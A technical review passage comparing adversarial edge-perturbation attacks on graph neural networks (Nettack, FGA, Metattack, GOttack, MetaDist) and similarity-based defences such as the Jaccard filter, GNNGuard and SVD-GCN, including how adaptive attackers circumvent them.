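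When an attacker changes features, each changed node or word counts towards the attack budget. The changed features then enter the averages of all the node's neighbours without using any more of the budget. If a hub is linked to 100 papers with four links each, its features have a weight of about 0.04 in each of 100 averages. A paper whose only link is to a paper with four links has a weight of 0.32 in one average. In total, the hub has about 14 times as much influence on its neighbours.

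Each added edge counts against the attacker's budget and adds a new neighbour only to the averages of the two nodes it joins. The new neighbour changes an average more when the average contains fewer other vectors, so an added edge has the greatest effect between nodes with few links.

The size of the feature change also matters. The hub has little influence on each neighbor, so a weight of 0.04 is enough to change a paper's predicted class only if the hub's features change a great deal. Ma and colleagues could change those features as much as they liked. A false edge instead brings in the features of an existing paper, which the attacker cannot exaggerate, so it needs a large weight to have an effect.

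Ngo and colleagues found that low-degree nodes are the easiest to flip in either case. RWCS ranks a hub highly only if its neighbours have few other links, and Structack adds edges directly to low-degree nodes. Some defenders concentrate their protection on these nodes. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) gives extra guidance to low-degree nodes and to nodes that differ from their neighbours, because attacks typically exploit both groups.

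One recent edge attack nevertheless targets hubs. *Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes an attacker who creates a new node with noisy features and labels for each of the n best-connected nodes and links it to that hub, so that the noise mixes with the hub's data during training. In a GCN, a new node with one link has a weight of 0.07 in the average of a hub that had 100 links, compared with 0.32 for a paper that had three. With ordinary features, the attacker would therefore do better to attach the new nodes to low-degree papers. Hubs become good targets only if the attacker can give the new nodes extreme features, since even a small weight can then shift the hub and, through it, many of its neighbours.

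## Choosing edges by their effect on a surrogate model

Structack links papers without using any information about their subjects. An attacker who also has the features and some labels can train a surrogate model and calculate how each false edge would change the surrogate's predictions. The attacks below, which are mainly grey-box, differ in how they estimate an edge's effect and in whether they account for the victim retraining on the perturbed graph.

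### Nettack and the exact change in the margin

Nettack's surrogate is the linearised GCN, which the attacker trains once on the clean graph. Let z(c) be the target's entry for class c in Â²XW, and let y be the class the attacker wants to move the target away from. For every edge e that the attacker could add or remove, Zügner and colleagues compute the target's new class scores z′ and rank the edge by

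s(e) = max z′(c) − z′(y), with the maximum over all classes c other than y.

The score s(e) is the classification margin with its sign reversed, so the surrogate misclassifies the target when s(e) is above zero. The attacker makes the change with the highest score, rescores the remaining candidates on the updated graph, and repeats until the budget runs out.

Before scoring candidate changes, the attacker discards those that would alter the graph's degree distribution too much. Zügner and colleagues fit a power law, in which the number of nodes with degree d falls as d^(−α), to the original and the perturbed graph. They then test whether two separate values of α fit the degrees better than one shared value. The attacker may make a change only if the test statistic stays below 0.004. This limit is strict, since two samples from the same power law would exceed it 95% of the time.

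With a budget of the target's degree plus two, a retrained GCN classified only 1% of targets correctly on Cora-ML, 2% on Citeseer and 6% on Polblogs. Because the budget grows with the target's degree, high-degree targets had little protection, and only 5% of those with more than 100 links were classified correctly.

### Gradient scores and their errors

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, replace the exact calculation with a derivative. In their attack, FGA, the attacker trains an ordinary GCN and treats the entries of the adjacency matrix as if they could vary continuously. If L is the cross-entropy loss on the target, the score is

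s(u,v) = (1 − 2Aᵤᵥ) · ½(∂L/∂Aᵤᵥ + ∂L/∂Aᵥᵤ).

The first factor is +1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one, because removing an edge lowers the entry. The attacker flips the highest-scoring pair and recomputes the gradient. FGA is faster than Nettack because one pass through the model scores every pair. The loss requires the target's true class, so an attacker who doesn't know it would have to use the surrogate's prediction instead.

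A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, but adding an edge changes its value from 0 to 1. In a one-layer linearised GCN, suppose the attacker considers linking the target u to a node v whose features favour the wrong class over the true one by c. The part of the gradient that differs between candidates is c/√(dᵤdᵥ), while the corresponding part of the actual change is c/√((dᵤ+1)(dᵥ+1)), because the new edge raises both nodes' degrees by one.

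Gradients overestimate the advantage of linking a target to low-degree nodes. Suppose the target has one link, so dᵤ = 2, and the attacker can connect it to either a node with one link and c = 1 or a node with four links and c = 1.5. The gradient is larger for the first node (0.50 against 0.47), but linking to the second does more damage (0.35 against 0.33).

Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against actual changes in loss and found that the two often differed even in sign. Their gradient baseline nearly matched Nettack on Cora-ML, leaving 3% of targets correctly classified. On Polblogs it left 41%, a worse result for the attacker than the 36% left by linking targets to random blogs of the other class.

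Chen, Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found FGA more effective than Nettack. When restricted to the target's own links, FGA needed an average of 3.2 changes to flip a target on Cora, against 6.1 for Nettack, and it also did better on Citeseer and Polblogs. But when Alom, Ngo and colleagues allowed one change per target in *GOttack* (2025), Nettack beat FGA in 13 of 15 combinations of graph and victim model. Nettack's degree test may explain part of the conflict, since FGA has no such restriction.

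### Metattack and the effect on training

Nettack and FGA hold the surrogate's weights fixed while scoring. In a poisoning attack, an edge can also do harm by changing the weights that the victim learns. Metattack, the untargeted attack of Zügner and Günnemann, includes this effect. If θ(A) denotes the weights after training on graph A, the score is

s(u,v) = (1 − 2Aᵤᵥ) · [ ∂L/∂Aᵤᵥ + (∂L/∂θ)(dθ/dAᵤᵥ) ].

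The first term in the brackets is the ordinary gradient. The attacker obtains the second by running 100 steps of gradient descent on the surrogate and differentiating back through all of them. The attacker then flips the best edge, resets the weights and retrains the surrogate for each new change.

L should measure the loss on unlabelled nodes, whose classes the attacker doesn't know. Zügner and Günnemann therefore train a surrogate on the clean graph and use its predictions as stand-in labels, called pseudo-labels.

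The second term accounts for nearly all of the damage, because the false edges do harm mainly by making the model learn the wrong weights. Changing 5% of the edges, chosen by the full score, raised a GCN's misclassification rate on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 24.5%. Using a version of the score that ignored the weights' dependence on the graph raised it only to 17.2%. In another test, Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the edges and swapped the weights learned on the clean and poisoned graphs. The clean-graph weights were still 83% accurate on the poisoned graph, down from 85% on the clean one, while the poisoned-graph weights were 52% accurate on the clean graph.

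About 80% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML added edges, and 71% of all changes added edges between nodes of different classes. DICE also adds edges between classes but does far less damage, so class differences alone don't explain which edges are harmful.

### PGD and PR-BCD

Greedy attacks never undo a choice. Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids this by giving every pair of nodes a weight Pᵤᵥ between 0 and 1, the extent to which the attacker flips it. The relaxed graph is

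A′ = A + (1 − 2A) ∘ P,

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. The attacker repeatedly moves P along the gradient of the loss. If the weights then add up to more than the budget, the attacker subtracts the same constant from all of them and clips the results to between 0 and 1, choosing the constant so that the total fits. At the end, the weights serve as probabilities: the attacker draws several sets of edges and keeps the most damaging set within the budget.

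PGD needs a weight for every pair of nodes, which means 194 million weights on PubMed. PR-BCD, from Geisler and colleagues, keeps weights only for a random block of pairs, so its memory use depends on the size of the block rather than on the square of the number of nodes. After each step, the attacker discards pairs whose weights have fallen to about zero and draws new ones.

| Attack | Score of an edge | Goal | What the attacker must hold |
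|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | exact change in a linear surrogate's margin | targeted | graph, features, some labels |
| FGA | gradient of the target's loss | targeted | the same, plus the target's label or a guess |
| Metattack | gradient through the surrogate's training | untargeted | graph, features, some labels |
| PGD, PR-BCD | final weight in a relaxed search | either | the same, or the victim's parameters in white-box versions |

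PGD's results vary greatly between studies. Hussain and colleagues found that it lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora by eight points at a 5% budget. At the same budget, Peng and Xu (2026) found in *Surrogate as Teacher* that PGD did no damage with a cross-entropy loss. Accuracy was 83.7% after the attack and 82.8% on the clean graph. A margin-based loss lowered accuracy to 80.5%. Both teams retrained the victim, but Hussain and colleagues gave PGD the victim's parameters.

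### The same few nodes again and again

In *Guard*, Li, Liao and colleagues (2022) examined which nodes such attacks connect to a target with false edges. They attacked papers in Cora and PubMed with three gradient attacks: FGA, IG-Attack, and SGA, which searches only a small subgraph around the target. Each target's budget equalled its degree. The 50 most frequently chosen nodes received nearly 90% of the false edges on Cora and nearly 80% on PubMed, where 50 nodes make up 0.25% of the graph.

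The form of the gradient explains most of this. Let rᵥ(c) be the score that v's own features give to class c, and pᵤ(c) the target's current class probabilities. In a linearised one-layer GCN, the gradient ranks possible new neighbours v of target u by

[ Σ pᵤ(c) rᵥ(c) − rᵥ(y) ] / √dᵥ, summed over the classes c.

The target affects this ranking only through its class y and its probabilities. Two targets of the same class with similar probabilities therefore have the same best partners. Cora has seven classes and an average degree of four, so a few dozen nodes could supply most of the false edges.

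The formula also favours low-degree nodes through √dᵥ, but the evidence for this is weaker than for repetition. Li and colleagues report that most of the 500 nodes chosen most often have one or two links, but 36% of all nodes in Cora and 63% in PubMed also have that few. Since the top 50 nodes get most of the false edges, the degrees of the other 450 are weak evidence of what a typical choice looks like.

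A defence built on this finding separates the two factors better. Li and colleagues removed any edge between a target and a node on a fixed list of suspects. They made one list from the lowest-degree nodes and another from a score that combines class evidence with low degree. The table shows a GCN's accuracy, in percent, on 1,000 targets attacked with SGA.

| Graph | Nodes on the list | No defence | Lowest-degree nodes | Combined score |
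|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 200 | 13.8 | 38.7 | 81.7 |
| PubMed | 500 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 77.6 |
| Reddit | 20,000 | 3.1 | 86.5 | 89.8 |

On PubMed, more than 12,000 papers have at most two links, so a list of the 500 lowest-degree papers is close to an arbitrary sample of them. On Reddit, only about 7,000 nodes have so few links, and the list covers them all. Low degree narrows the set of candidates, and the attacker picks among them based on their features. The test did not include an adaptive attacker, who could choose partners not on the list.

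### Graph orbits

Alom and colleagues describe the chosen nodes by their position in graphlets instead of by degree. A graphlet is a small connected subgraph that includes every edge the graph has between its nodes. Two nodes in a graphlet share an orbit if they can be swapped, along with other nodes where necessary, without changing the pattern. In a path of five nodes, for example, the two ends share one orbit, their neighbours share another, and the middle node has its own. The 30 graphlets with two to five nodes contain 73 orbits in all.

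Orbit 15 is the end of that five-node path. Orbits 18 and 19 are positions in a five-node graph shaped like a Y, with a stem two edges long and two arms of one edge each. Orbit 18 is the tip of the stem, and orbit 19 is the tip of either arm.

To classify a node, Alom and colleagues count how often it occupies each of the 73 orbits and take the two orbits with the highest counts. If these are orbits 15 and 18, in either order, the node belongs to category 1518. The table gives the percentage of nodes in this category and the percentage of first choices that were in it.

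| Graph | All nodes | Nettack | FGA | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 24.0 | 77.0 | 60.0 | 51.0 |
| Citeseer | 22.0 | 51.6 | 20.0 | 37.0 |
| Polblogs | 9.4 | 97.5 | 37.5 | 52.0 |
| PubMed | 20.1 | 25.0 | not given | not given |
| BlogCatalog | 3.3 | 2.5 | not given | not given |

Alom and colleagues conclude that gradient-based attacks, in which they include Nettack, predominantly choose 1518 nodes. This holds for Nettack on the first three graphs. On PubMed the preference is slight, and it reverses for Nettack's second change, when 10% of its choices are 1518 nodes. On BlogCatalog, a dense social network with low homophily, Nettack's first choices show no preference for 1518 nodes, although 22.5% of its second choices are of this type.

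The repetition that Li and colleagues found also makes these percentages less informative. Each run had 40 targets, so Nettack's 97.5% on Polblogs means 39 of 40, which could come from a single blog chosen 39 times. FGA's first choices on Polblogs were all in two categories, 37.5% in 1518 and 62.5% in another. The graph has only two classes, so FGA may have repeatedly chosen one node for each class. Counting the distinct nodes chosen would show whether the attacks favour the category or just a few of its members.

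### GOttack's shorter list of candidates

GOttack is similar to Nettack but considers fewer candidate nodes. The attacker counts orbits once for the whole graph, keeps only the 1518 nodes as possible partners for the target, and ranks them by the same surrogate margin. As in Nettack, the attacker needs the whole graph, the features and the training labels. The table compares the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified after one change, and the total running time in seconds.

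| Graph | Nettack, % | GOttack, % | SGA, % | Nettack, s | GOttack, s | SGA, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 34.1 | 41.5 | 41.1 | 60 | 48 | 32 |
| Citeseer | 46.0 | 46.1 | 41.1 | 46 | 42 | 41 |
| Polblogs | 38.0 | 41.1 | 37.1 | 175 | 140 | 164 |
| PubMed | 50.0 | 57.1 | 57.0 | 244 | 247 | 68 |
| BlogCatalog | 20.0 | 22.0 | 24.0 | 917 | 512 | 336 |

On Cora, the list shrinks by three quarters but the attack takes only a fifth less time, so most of the time must go to steps that a shorter list does not speed up. Alom and colleagues say that GOttack takes about 55% of the time of the fastest competing attack, but that figure fits only the comparison with Nettack on BlogCatalog. FGA (223 seconds), PR-BCD (259 seconds) and SGA were all faster than GOttack on that graph. Counting orbits took 471 seconds there because the number of small subgraphs grows steeply with degree.

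Alom and colleagues also attacked GraphSAGE and GIN, a GNN that adds up neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them. The overall misclassification rates they report across all 15 combinations, 52.1% for GOttack and 47.0% for Nettack, are medians. The means are 45.9% for GOttack, 44.8% for Nettack and 46.3% for SGA, so with one change the three attacks are about equally strong.

For a single change, the highest-scoring edge from the shorter list of 1518 nodes can at most match the highest-scoring edge among all nodes, unless Nettack's degree test rules out the latter. GOttack's seven-point lead on Cora must therefore come from that test, from how well the edges transfer from the surrogate to the victim, or from chance. The lead amounts to three targets in 40, and results varied by five or six points between runs.

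The experiments support the claim that an attacker can ignore three quarters of Cora with little or no loss of effectiveness against a GCN. With five changes, GOttack caused a GCN to misclassify 71% of the targets, compared with 70% for Nettack. GOttack's lead was much larger against GraphSAGE, at 92% to 77%, but it was slightly weaker than Nettack against GIN.

The choice of category also mattered on Cora, where lists built from three other pairs of orbits reached 58% to 65% against the GCN and 53% to 59% against GraphSAGE. It made little difference on Citeseer with a GCN, where 1518 reached 78% and the others reached 72% to 76%.

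### Do orbits 15 and 18 mark remote nodes?

Alom and colleagues explain the category by distance. They argue that nodes at the tips of long, thin subgraphs lie on the periphery of the graph, so linking a target to one connects it to a remote region with different labels. They support this with a theorem about hitting time, the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from one node to another. According to the theorem, nodes in orbits 15 and 18 have the longest hitting times and are therefore the best routes to remote parts of the graph.

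A node can have a long hitting time even from a neighbouring node if its degree is low. On a connected graph, the average number of steps a random walker takes to return to a node is twice the number of edges divided by the node's degree. For a paper with one link in Cora's main component, that is 10,138 steps. The first step always leads to the paper's only neighbour, so a walker starting at that neighbour takes 10,137 steps on average to reach the paper. The proof relies on the node having a single link, and would apply equally to a single-link node in orbit 19.

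The measurements don't support the distance explanation either. On Cora, an attack through 1518 nodes brought an average of 3.36 papers of other classes and 0.92 of the target's own class within two steps of the target. Attacks through the three other categories brought in slightly more papers, and a slightly larger share of them belonged to other classes.

The GCN's weights suggest a simpler explanation. Suppose a node v links only to k, k has two other neighbours, and every node farther out leads to four new ones. Then v is the end of 32 five-node paths, the stem tip of 12 Y shapes and an arm tip of 8 others, which puts it in category 1518. If k had six other neighbours, the counts would be 96, 36 and 120, and v would be in category 1519.

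Nodes in category 1518 therefore tend to have few links, as do their neighbours. In a two-layer GCN, a false edge to v also brings in k's features, with 1.4 times as much weight in the first case as in the second. This would also explain why nodes in category 1518 do more damage while bringing in fewer papers. Choosing a list of the same size by the degrees of each node and its neighbours would test this explanation, and would take much less computation than finding orbits.

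### Divergence as the attack's objective

Peng and Xu's MetaDist is an untargeted poisoning attack. Like Metattack, it computes gradients through the training process, but it uses a different loss. It uses KL divergence to compare a node's predictions before and after the attack, rather than to score pairs of nodes.

1. Train a surrogate, called the teacher, on the clean graph.
2. Train a second surrogate, called the student, on the graph as perturbed so far.
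3. Move the teacher's weights one step along the student's final training gradient, and have both models predict class probabilities for every unlabelled node.
4. Average KL(q‖p) over these nodes, where q is the student's prediction and p the teacher's.
5. Differentiate this average with respect to each possible edge, through the student's training, and flip the edge that promises the largest increase.
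6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The teacher's probabilities serve as soft pseudo-labels, whereas Metattack's hard pseudo-labels record only the most likely class, so a 51% guess counts as much as a 99% one. The small update in step 3 keeps the teacher usable as the graph becomes less like the one it trained on. Retraining it fully would make it identical to the student and remove the difference the attack tries to increase.

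Peng and Xu call KL(q‖p) the reverse KL divergence and KL(p‖q) the forward one. The order of the arguments determines which nodes the attack works on. Suppose there are two classes, and the teacher gives a node's first class a probability of 0.99. For three predictions by the student, the table shows how sensitive each loss is to that node's class scores, measured by the sum of the absolute derivatives.

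| Loss | Student gives first class 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with a hard label | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.98 | 1.96 |
| Negative probability | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 2.30 | 0.18 |

Cross-entropy and forward KL give the largest gradients to nodes that the student already misclassifies by a wide margin, which wastes the perturbation budget. Reverse KL and the negative-probability loss from Liu and colleagues' GraD attack concentrate on nodes near the decision boundary.

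Peng and Xu attribute part of reverse KL's advantage over GraD to its larger gradients. Larger gradients alone cannot help, because multiplying every edge's score by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. Reverse KL more plausibly helps by giving more weight to nodes that the teacher classified with high confidence. With the student at 0.50, its pull is 2.30 if the teacher's probability is 0.99 but only 0.20 if it is 0.60. The attack therefore uses less of its budget on nodes whose pseudo-labels may be wrong.

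The next table gives a retrained GCN's percent accuracy after each attack changed 5% of the edges.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.8 | 72.1 | 95.2 | 85.6 |
| Metattack | 75.2 | 68.3 | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| GraD | 69.5 | 60.5 | 74.4 | 79.9 |
| MetaDist with forward KL | 75.0 | 67.4 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| MetaDist with a fixed teacher | 68.4 | 61.5 | 72.4 | 76.3 |
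| MetaDist | 67.2 | 57.6 | 68.1 | 73.8 |

Reversing the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence strengthens the attack by 4.8 to 9.8 points. With forward KL, the attack does little better than Metattack on Cora and Citeseer, as expected from their similar gradients. With a fixed teacher, MetaDist is slightly weaker than GraD on Citeseer and about one point stronger on Cora, but results on Cora also varied by about one point between runs. Most of the gain over Metattack on these two graphs therefore comes from ignoring nodes that are already misclassified, which GraD also does. Updating the teacher adds another one to four points.

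Peng and Xu also found that MetaDist mostly caused confident errors, while GraD left many misclassified nodes with probabilities of 0.4 to 0.7 for the wrong class. Confident errors should be harder for a defence to reverse. On Polblogs, MetaDist lowered the accuracy of ProGNN, a defence that learns a cleaned version of the graph, from 95.6% to 85.6%, and no other attack they tried brought it below 90%.

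The damage depends heavily on how closely the victim resembles the surrogate, which was a GCN. On Cora, MetaDist lowered accuracy by 15.5 points when the victim was a GCN and by 5.8 points when it was a GAT. Peng and Xu limit only the number of changed edges, so their attacker does not have to pass the degree test that Zügner and Günnemann imposed on Metattack.

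## Feature similarity as a sign of attack edges and as a filter against them

Attacks based on a surrogate model mostly add edges between nodes of different classes, and such nodes tend to have different features. A defender can therefore score every edge by how similar its two nodes' features are, and delete or weaken the lowest-scoring edges. An attacker who expects this has to give up some of the most damaging edges or find harmful ones between nodes with similar features.

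### The Jaccard filter

In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019, a different team from the one that linearised the GCN) first tested a single paper that Nettack had made a GCN misclassify with a confidence of 0.998. They retrained the GCN on the same perturbed graph but let it learn a weight for each edge, and it classified the paper correctly with a confidence of 0.912. The learned weights were low for most of the edges between papers with little overlap in words. The target paper shared words with all of its true neighbours, so every one of its edges with a Jaccard similarity of zero came from the attack.

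Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern elsewhere in the graph. For a paper with three links, Nettack removed the link to one paper with a similarity of 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with it. They also plotted the similarities between linked papers before and after a gradient attack, for papers that the GCN had classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.8. The attack greatly increased the number of neighbours with low similarity.

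They concluded that a defender does not need to learn weights. Their filter makes one pass over the graph before training and deletes every edge whose two nodes have a Jaccard similarity of zero. On clean graphs, this barely changed accuracy, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. (They call the first graph Cora-ML, but its 2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges are those of Cora.) The table gives the percentage of 40 attacked papers that a retrained GCN classified correctly.

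| Attack | Cora, no filter | Cora, filter | Citeseer, no filter | Citeseer, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss | 2.5 | 62.5 | 2.5 | 82.5 |
| Gradient of the class probability | 0 | 77.5 | 5.0 | 77.5 |
| The same, averaged over several steps | 0 | 75.0 | 2.5 | 80.0 |
| Nettack | 2.5 | 60.0 | 2.5 | 77.5 |

Wu and colleagues describe the filter as independent of the attack. However, none of these attackers knew about the filter, so the results show only that four attacks on an undefended GCN favour similar kinds of edges. The filter also needs node features, so it can't be used on graphs without them, such as Polblogs.

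### Why dissimilar neighbours do damage

A GCN relies on homophily. In the main component of Cora, 80% of edges join papers of the same class, and in Citeseer 74% do, according to Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*

Suppose a target paper and its three neighbours all belong to class A, and the words in each paper give A a lead of 1 over class B. In a one-layer GCN that averages over the target and its neighbours, the target's lead is also 1. Adding a false neighbour whose words favour B by 1 reduces the lead to (4 − 1)/5, or 0.6, and the attacker needs five such neighbours to make it negative. If the false neighbours' words favour B by 3, two are enough, since (4 − 6)/6 is about −0.33. The strongest false neighbours are therefore papers whose words clearly indicate another class, and these are likely to share few words with the target.

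The example also shows why attackers mostly add edges. Removing one true neighbour leaves the average at 1, because the remaining papers all count equally towards A. A removal helps the attacker only by giving false neighbours added later more weight in the average. Changing a word is weaker still, as Wu and colleagues point out, because it alters one feature, while a new neighbour shifts all of them.

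Dissimilar features are only an indirect sign that an edge is harmful, though. The filter can delete a useful edge between two papers on the same subject because they share no words, or keep an edge that could flip a prediction because two papers on different subjects share a few common words. An attacker who knows about the filter can look for harmful edges that it would keep.

### Weighting edges by cosine similarity

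Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, weaken suspicious edges gradually and repeat the comparison in every layer of the network. In the first layer they compare the nodes' features, and in later layers the vectors that the network has computed from them. If s(u,v) is the cosine similarity of u and its neighbour v, the weight of v in u's average is

α(u,v) = [ s(u,v) / Σ s(u,w) ] · n/(n + 1),

where the sum runs over u's neighbours w, and n is the number of neighbours with a non-zero similarity. The node itself gets the remaining 1/(n + 1). A learned rule then deletes edges with low weights, and each layer mixes its weights with those of the layer before, so that the graph does not change abruptly.

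If a paper has three true neighbours with similarities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and a false one with a similarity of 0.05, the false neighbour gets a weight of 0.047, compared with 0.2 in a plain average. If the attacker instead finds a harmful neighbour with a similarity of 0.25, that neighbour gets a weight of 0.19, so the defence has almost no effect on it.

Zhang and Zitnik used Nettack to attack 40 nodes per graph, with a budget equal to the target's degree. They also tested SVD-GCN, a defence that uses only the links. Nettack's false edges mostly affect the weaker patterns of links, so SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation that keeps only the strongest patterns. The table gives a GCN's percent accuracy on the targets. The third graph, ogbn-arxiv, contains about 170,000 computer-science papers.

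| Graph | No defence | Jaccard filter | SVD-GCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 25.0 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 70.5 |
| Citeseer | 17.5 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 72.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 23.5 | 30.5 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

GNNGuard helped against Metattack mainly when the attack changed many edges. On Cora, it raised accuracy from 53.1% to 72.9% with 25% of the edges changed, but only from 77.1% to 77.6% with 5% changed.

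Zhang and Zitnik also adapted the defence to a heterophilous graph. They generated graphs in which a node's class depends on its position in a small pattern of links, and compared nodes by how often they occupy each of the 73 graphlet orbits. Under Nettack, the adapted defence raised a GCN's accuracy from 38.5% to 71.5%. A similarity filter can work without homophily, but the defender has to know how nodes joined by true edges resemble each other.

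The released code differs from the published formula. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, the code omits the learned deletion rule and instead drops edges with a cosine similarity below 0.1. It then applies an exponential to the scaled similarities, which brings the surviving weights much closer together. In the example above, a false neighbour with a similarity of 0.11 would get about 80% of the weight of the most similar true neighbour before the usual weighting by degree, compared with 37% under the published formula. Most of the code's protection therefore comes from the 0.1 cut-off, and an attacker whose edges stay above it faces little further resistance.

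### Scoring edges by the divergence between predictions

Jaccard and cosine similarity compare words, but the damage depends on classes. Gu and colleagues therefore train a surrogate on the graph they want to clean and compare its predictions for the two ends of each edge. The score is

S(u,v) = −KL(pᵤ‖pᵥ) − KL(pᵥ‖pᵤ),

where pᵤ and pᵥ are the predicted class probabilities. The lowest scores mark the most suspicious edges.

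This method has a weakness that word-based filters lack, because the defender trains the surrogate on a graph that may already contain false edges. Suppose a paper belongs to class A, and the surrogate's predictions for classes A and B are (0.9, 0.1) for a true neighbour and (0.1, 0.9) for a false one. If the surrogate gives the paper itself (0.9, 0.1), the false edge has a divergence of 3.5 and the true edge has zero. But if the attack has already moved the paper's prediction to (0.2, 0.8), the false edge has a divergence of only 0.08 and the true edge has 2.5, so the filter would delete the true edge first.

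To guard against this, Gu and colleagues add a KL term for the nodes' raw features, which false edges do not alter. Word lists contain zeros, which make KL infinite, so a defender has to smooth the lists first. They also clean the graph in rounds, deleting few edges at first, retraining the surrogate, and deleting more as its predictions improve.

They tested deleting all edges beyond a fixed threshold and deleting a fixed percentage of the remaining edges. The table shows a GCN's percent accuracy under Metattack, apparently on Cora-ML, when the defender never removes all of a node's edges.

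| Edges changed by the attacker | No filter | Jaccard, threshold | Jaccard, percentage | KL, threshold | KL, percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 85.4 | 84.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| 5% | 79.6 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 84.7 | 84.4 |
| 10% | 74.0 | 75.6 | 78.7 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| 25% | 56.2 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 73.9 | 70.0 |

The KL score does better under attack in every comparison, but Gu and colleagues chose its threshold with this dataset in mind and advise against using a threshold without such knowledge. In the percentage columns, which are the fairer comparison, KL leads by 2.4 points at a 5% budget, 5.3 at 10% and 2.8 at 25%. On clean graphs, cosine and Jaccard similarity gave almost identical results, while an SVD filter lowered accuracy on Cora from 83.4% to 78.5%, a drop that Gu and colleagues consider too large.

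None of the studies discussed here filters edges by JS divergence or Wasserstein distance. Both would avoid KL divergence's oversensitivity to very small probabilities, but they would not correct a surrogate that has learned from false edges.

### Attacks designed around the defence

All the accuracies above come from attackers who ignored the defence. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attacker who is not allowed to link two nodes whose Jaccard similarity is below a threshold, since a filter would delete the edge.

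Mujkanovic and colleagues systematically tested such adaptive attacks. They sorted 49 published defences by approach and picked seven, including the Jaccard filter, GNNGuard, SVD-GCN and ProGNN, before running any experiments. Their attacker knows the model's parameters, the data and every detail of the defence, and is restricted only in how many edges it can change.

They adapted the attack to each defence separately:

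- Against the Jaccard filter, the attacker skips every candidate edge that the filter would delete. Gradient attacks do this without any change, because a deleted edge has a gradient of zero. Building a first working attack took about half an hour.
- Against GNNGuard, they arranged the calculation so that edges below the 0.1 cut-off still have a usable gradient, and they increased a small constant to avoid numerical errors.
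- Against SVD-GCN, gradients through the low-rank approximation were too unstable to use. They replaced it with a score for how much of each new edge the approximation would keep, and multiplied the edge's estimated effect by that score. This took about three days.

The score for SVD-GCN explains which edges survive the defence. SVD-GCN approximates the adjacency matrix using its r strongest eigenvectors, v₁ to vᵣ. The matrix P = Σ vₖvₖᵀ projects onto these eigenvectors, and its diagonal entry Pᵤᵤ is close to 1 if the approximation preserves changes to u's links and close to 0 if it discards them. A new edge between u and v gets the weight (Pᵤᵤ + Pᵥᵥ)/2. The strongest eigenvectors have a few large entries, usually at well-connected nodes, so an edge between two such nodes is likely to survive.

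For untargeted attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues summarised robustness over many budgets by plotting accuracy against budget and measuring the area between this curve and the accuracy of a neural network that ignores the graph. Once a GNN's accuracy falls below that network's, the defender would do better to discard the links. For targeted attacks, they used the whole area under the curve. They compared the adaptive attacks with ones designed on an ordinary GCN and then applied to the defended model.

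Adaptive attacks lowered these robustness figures by an average of 40%. Almost half of the defences were less robust than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were about equally robust. Poor settings do not explain the result, because the team had tuned both the defences and the GCN for robustness. The main tests used only Citeseer and the main component of Cora, but the team also ran a cosine version of the Jaccard filter on ogbn-arxiv. It gave some protection against a non-adaptive attack, but against an adaptive attack it was slightly worse than no defence.

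### Which edges the adaptive attackers chose

Mujkanovic and colleagues also measured the pairs of nodes between which the strongest attacks added or removed edges. The table gives the averages for untargeted attacks.

| Property of the chosen pairs | Undefended GCN | Jaccard filter | GNNGuard | SVD-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.028 | 0.037 | 0.095 | 0.025 |
| Pairs in the same class, % | 2.3 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
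| Degree of the nodes | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 19.9 |
| Changes that remove an edge, % | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The Jaccard filter hardly restricts the attacker. With a threshold of zero, it keeps any edge between papers that share at least one word, and two papers with 20 words each that share one word have a similarity of only 0.026. The attacker therefore chooses slightly more similar pairs than against an undefended GCN, and nearly 98% of these pairs still join papers from different classes.

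GNNGuard changes the attacker's choice of edges more. Two papers with 20 words each need two words in common to reach a cosine similarity of 0.1. The pairs chosen against GNNGuard have more than three times the Jaccard similarity of those chosen against an undefended GCN. Their similarity is close to the 0.113 of the true edge that Nettack removed in the example from Wu and colleagues. Yet 93% of them join different classes, so the attacker can evidently find enough papers that cover different subjects in similar vocabularies.

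In targeted attacks on GNNGuard, 13.9% of the changes removed an edge, compared with 2.3% for an undefended GCN. Removing edges makes sense against a defence that inspects only existing edges and cannot restore missing ones. The share of changes involving two nodes of the same class was also higher, at 14.2% compared with 2.7%. Mujkanovic and colleagues take this higher homophily as a sign that the defence blocks some edges between classes. The removals may account for most of the increase, because the original edges mostly join nodes of the same class. If so, nearly all the added edges still joined different classes.

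Attackers usually prefer low-degree nodes, but against SVD-GCN they choose high-degree ones. The chosen nodes had an average degree of about 20, ten times as high as in attacks on an undefended GCN. A false edge at a hub normally has little weight, but it survives SVD-GCN's approximation, while an edge between low-degree papers does not. On Cora, changing 2% of the edges in this way pushed accuracy below 24%. SVD-GCN had nearly doubled accuracy under Nettack in Zhang and Zitnik's test, but here it was much weaker than no defence.

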